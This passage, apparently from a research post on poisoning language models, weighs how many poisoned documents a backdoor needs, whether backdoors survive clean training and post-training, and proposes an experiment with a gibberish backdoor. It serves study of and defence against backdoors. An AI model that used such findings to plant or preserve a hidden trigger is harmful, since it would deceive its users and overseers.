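If r is 5%, the required number of poisoned documents rises from 250 to 5,000. The formula doesn't include the amount of clean data in the poisoned stage, so the required number could be much higher without growing with the dataset.

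But the assumption of proportional growth is doubtful. Once a model predicts the attacker's answer almost perfectly, further poisoned examples produce small gradient steps and may add little strength. In the Llama experiment, the backdoor did not survive training on 100,000 clean examples, even with more poison at the start. In the agent experiment, about 500,000 documents with the rare trigger gave the largest model a success rate of only 1.8% on a single try. For some backdoors and some kinds of later training, perhaps no practical number of poisoned examples is enough.

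A direct test would keep the poisoned documents and the post-training the same, vary the amount of clean pretraining data, and measure the backdoor before and after post-training. The gibberish backdoor would suit this test, since researchers can measure it at both points and Zhang and colleagues have shown that it can survive post-training.
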